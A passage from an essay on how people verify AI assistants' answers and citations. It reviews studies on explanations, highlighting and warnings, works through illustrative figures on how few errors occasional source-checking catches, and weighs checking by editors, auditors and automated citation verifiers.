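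Si and colleagues concluded that reading the passages was more reliable. That depends on how often the explanations are right. If $a$ is the share of right explanations, and people behave as they did in this experiment, explanations lead to more correct judgments than passages when

$$0.87a + 0.35(1-a) > 0.79a + 0.54(1-a)$$

which is true when $a$ is above about 0.70. For a model that is right 95% of the time, accuracy would be 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. Explanations from a good model therefore help people on average, but people would still accept about two-thirds of its wrong verdicts.

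### Making the evidence easier to check

Finding the relevant sentence on a long page takes time, even for professionals. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed reviewers of scholarly work, and 72 of 203 wanted help finding the exact passage that supports a claim. Another 38 requests were for help judging whether the claim was faithful to its source. Few assistants split an answer into separate claims and match each one with evidence from the source papers, as the interface in *PaperTrail* (2026) does.

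In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlighted the facts in a question that its answer relied on and the places in the answer where it used them. People then judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading problems were right. They took about 47 seconds per answer with the highlights, nearly 25% less than without them. But the highlights also tended to make people accept wrong answers, which the paper compares to the effect of misleading citations. Faster checking isn't necessarily better, because highlights direct attention to the text the model chose and away from the rest.

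Highlighting can also mark doubtful claims. In another part of Li and Aral's experiment, orange marked statements that Google had found evidence against or had found no evidence to support, and some answers also had green for supported statements. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, more than links had raised it. People also spent about five seconds less on each question, so the warnings made them more cautious without making them look more closely. But these answers had no links, and a warning next to a link might work differently.

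### How many errors a reader catches

Invented figures can illustrate the effect of checking so rarely. In this example, an assistant gives 100 answers with sources, and 10 of the answers are wrong. Opening the source would reveal seven of the errors but not the other three, for example because the source contains the same mistake. One reader opens one source in 20, chosen at random, and another opens every source.

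| | Opens one in 20 | Opens every source |
|---|---|---|
| Sources opened | 5 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 7 × 1/20 = 0.35 | 7 |
| Errors missed | 9.65 | 3 |
| Sources opened per error caught | 14 | 14 |

The first reader catches about one error in every 286 answers and is hardly better protected than someone who never checks. At the 1% click rate in Pew's data, a reader would catch one error in about 1,400 answers. These figures are optimistic because they assume the reader always notices the mistake after opening the source.

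Both readers open about 14 sources for each error they catch, so the one who checks only occasionally isn't necessarily lazy. Checking a film's release date isn't worthwhile if an error would matter less than the time needed to open 14 pages, but it makes sense to check a drug dose every time.

Readers can catch more errors by checking the answers they doubt. Suppose 20 of the 100 answers seem doubtful, and these include five of the seven errors that a source would expose. A reader who opens the sources for five of these 20 answers, chosen at random, will catch 5 × 5/20 = 1.25 errors on average, more than three times as many as before. This works only if the answers that seem doubtful are wrong more often than the others, and the confidence of participants in the video experiment suggests that people are poor at noticing which answers are likely to be wrong without help.

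### Checking by a few

Most readers may not need to check the evidence themselves if someone else does. An editor who opens every source before publishing an article protects all its readers, and an auditor who finds a high error rate can warn people or put pressure on the company. This is a good argument for showing evidence even if hardly anyone opens it. Editors and auditors can also check closed-book answers, but they have to find the evidence first.

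Checkers can protect other readers only if they see the same answers as those readers, or at least a fair sample. A correction to an encyclopedia article reaches everyone who reads it afterwards, but a chat assistant writes a new answer for each user. Pew Research Center notes that even the AI summary for a particular Google search may change over time. Someone must also act on what the checkers find, because a developer who spots a bad citation and just closes the page doesn't protect anyone else. A recent audit can also show readers how reliable a system has been, if it covers questions like theirs.

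Automated verifiers could check each answer before the reader sees it. *SemanticCite* (2025) presents a tool that compares a citation with the full text of its source and returns a verdict, a confidence score and the most relevant extracts, so a person can check the verdict. Using an ordinary assistant for this is riskier. *CiteAudit* (2026) reports that leading commercial models were surprisingly bad at checking references, and that users can neither force them to search nor see clearly what their verdicts are based on.

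If a verifier opens all 100 sources in the illustration and recognizes 80% of the seven errors they expose, it catches 5.6 errors on each reader's behalf, 16 times as many as a reader who opens one source in 20. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 90 right answers, it raises 4.5 false alarms. Nearly half of its warnings are then mistaken, and someone still has to open the sources for the flagged answers to find out which warnings those are.
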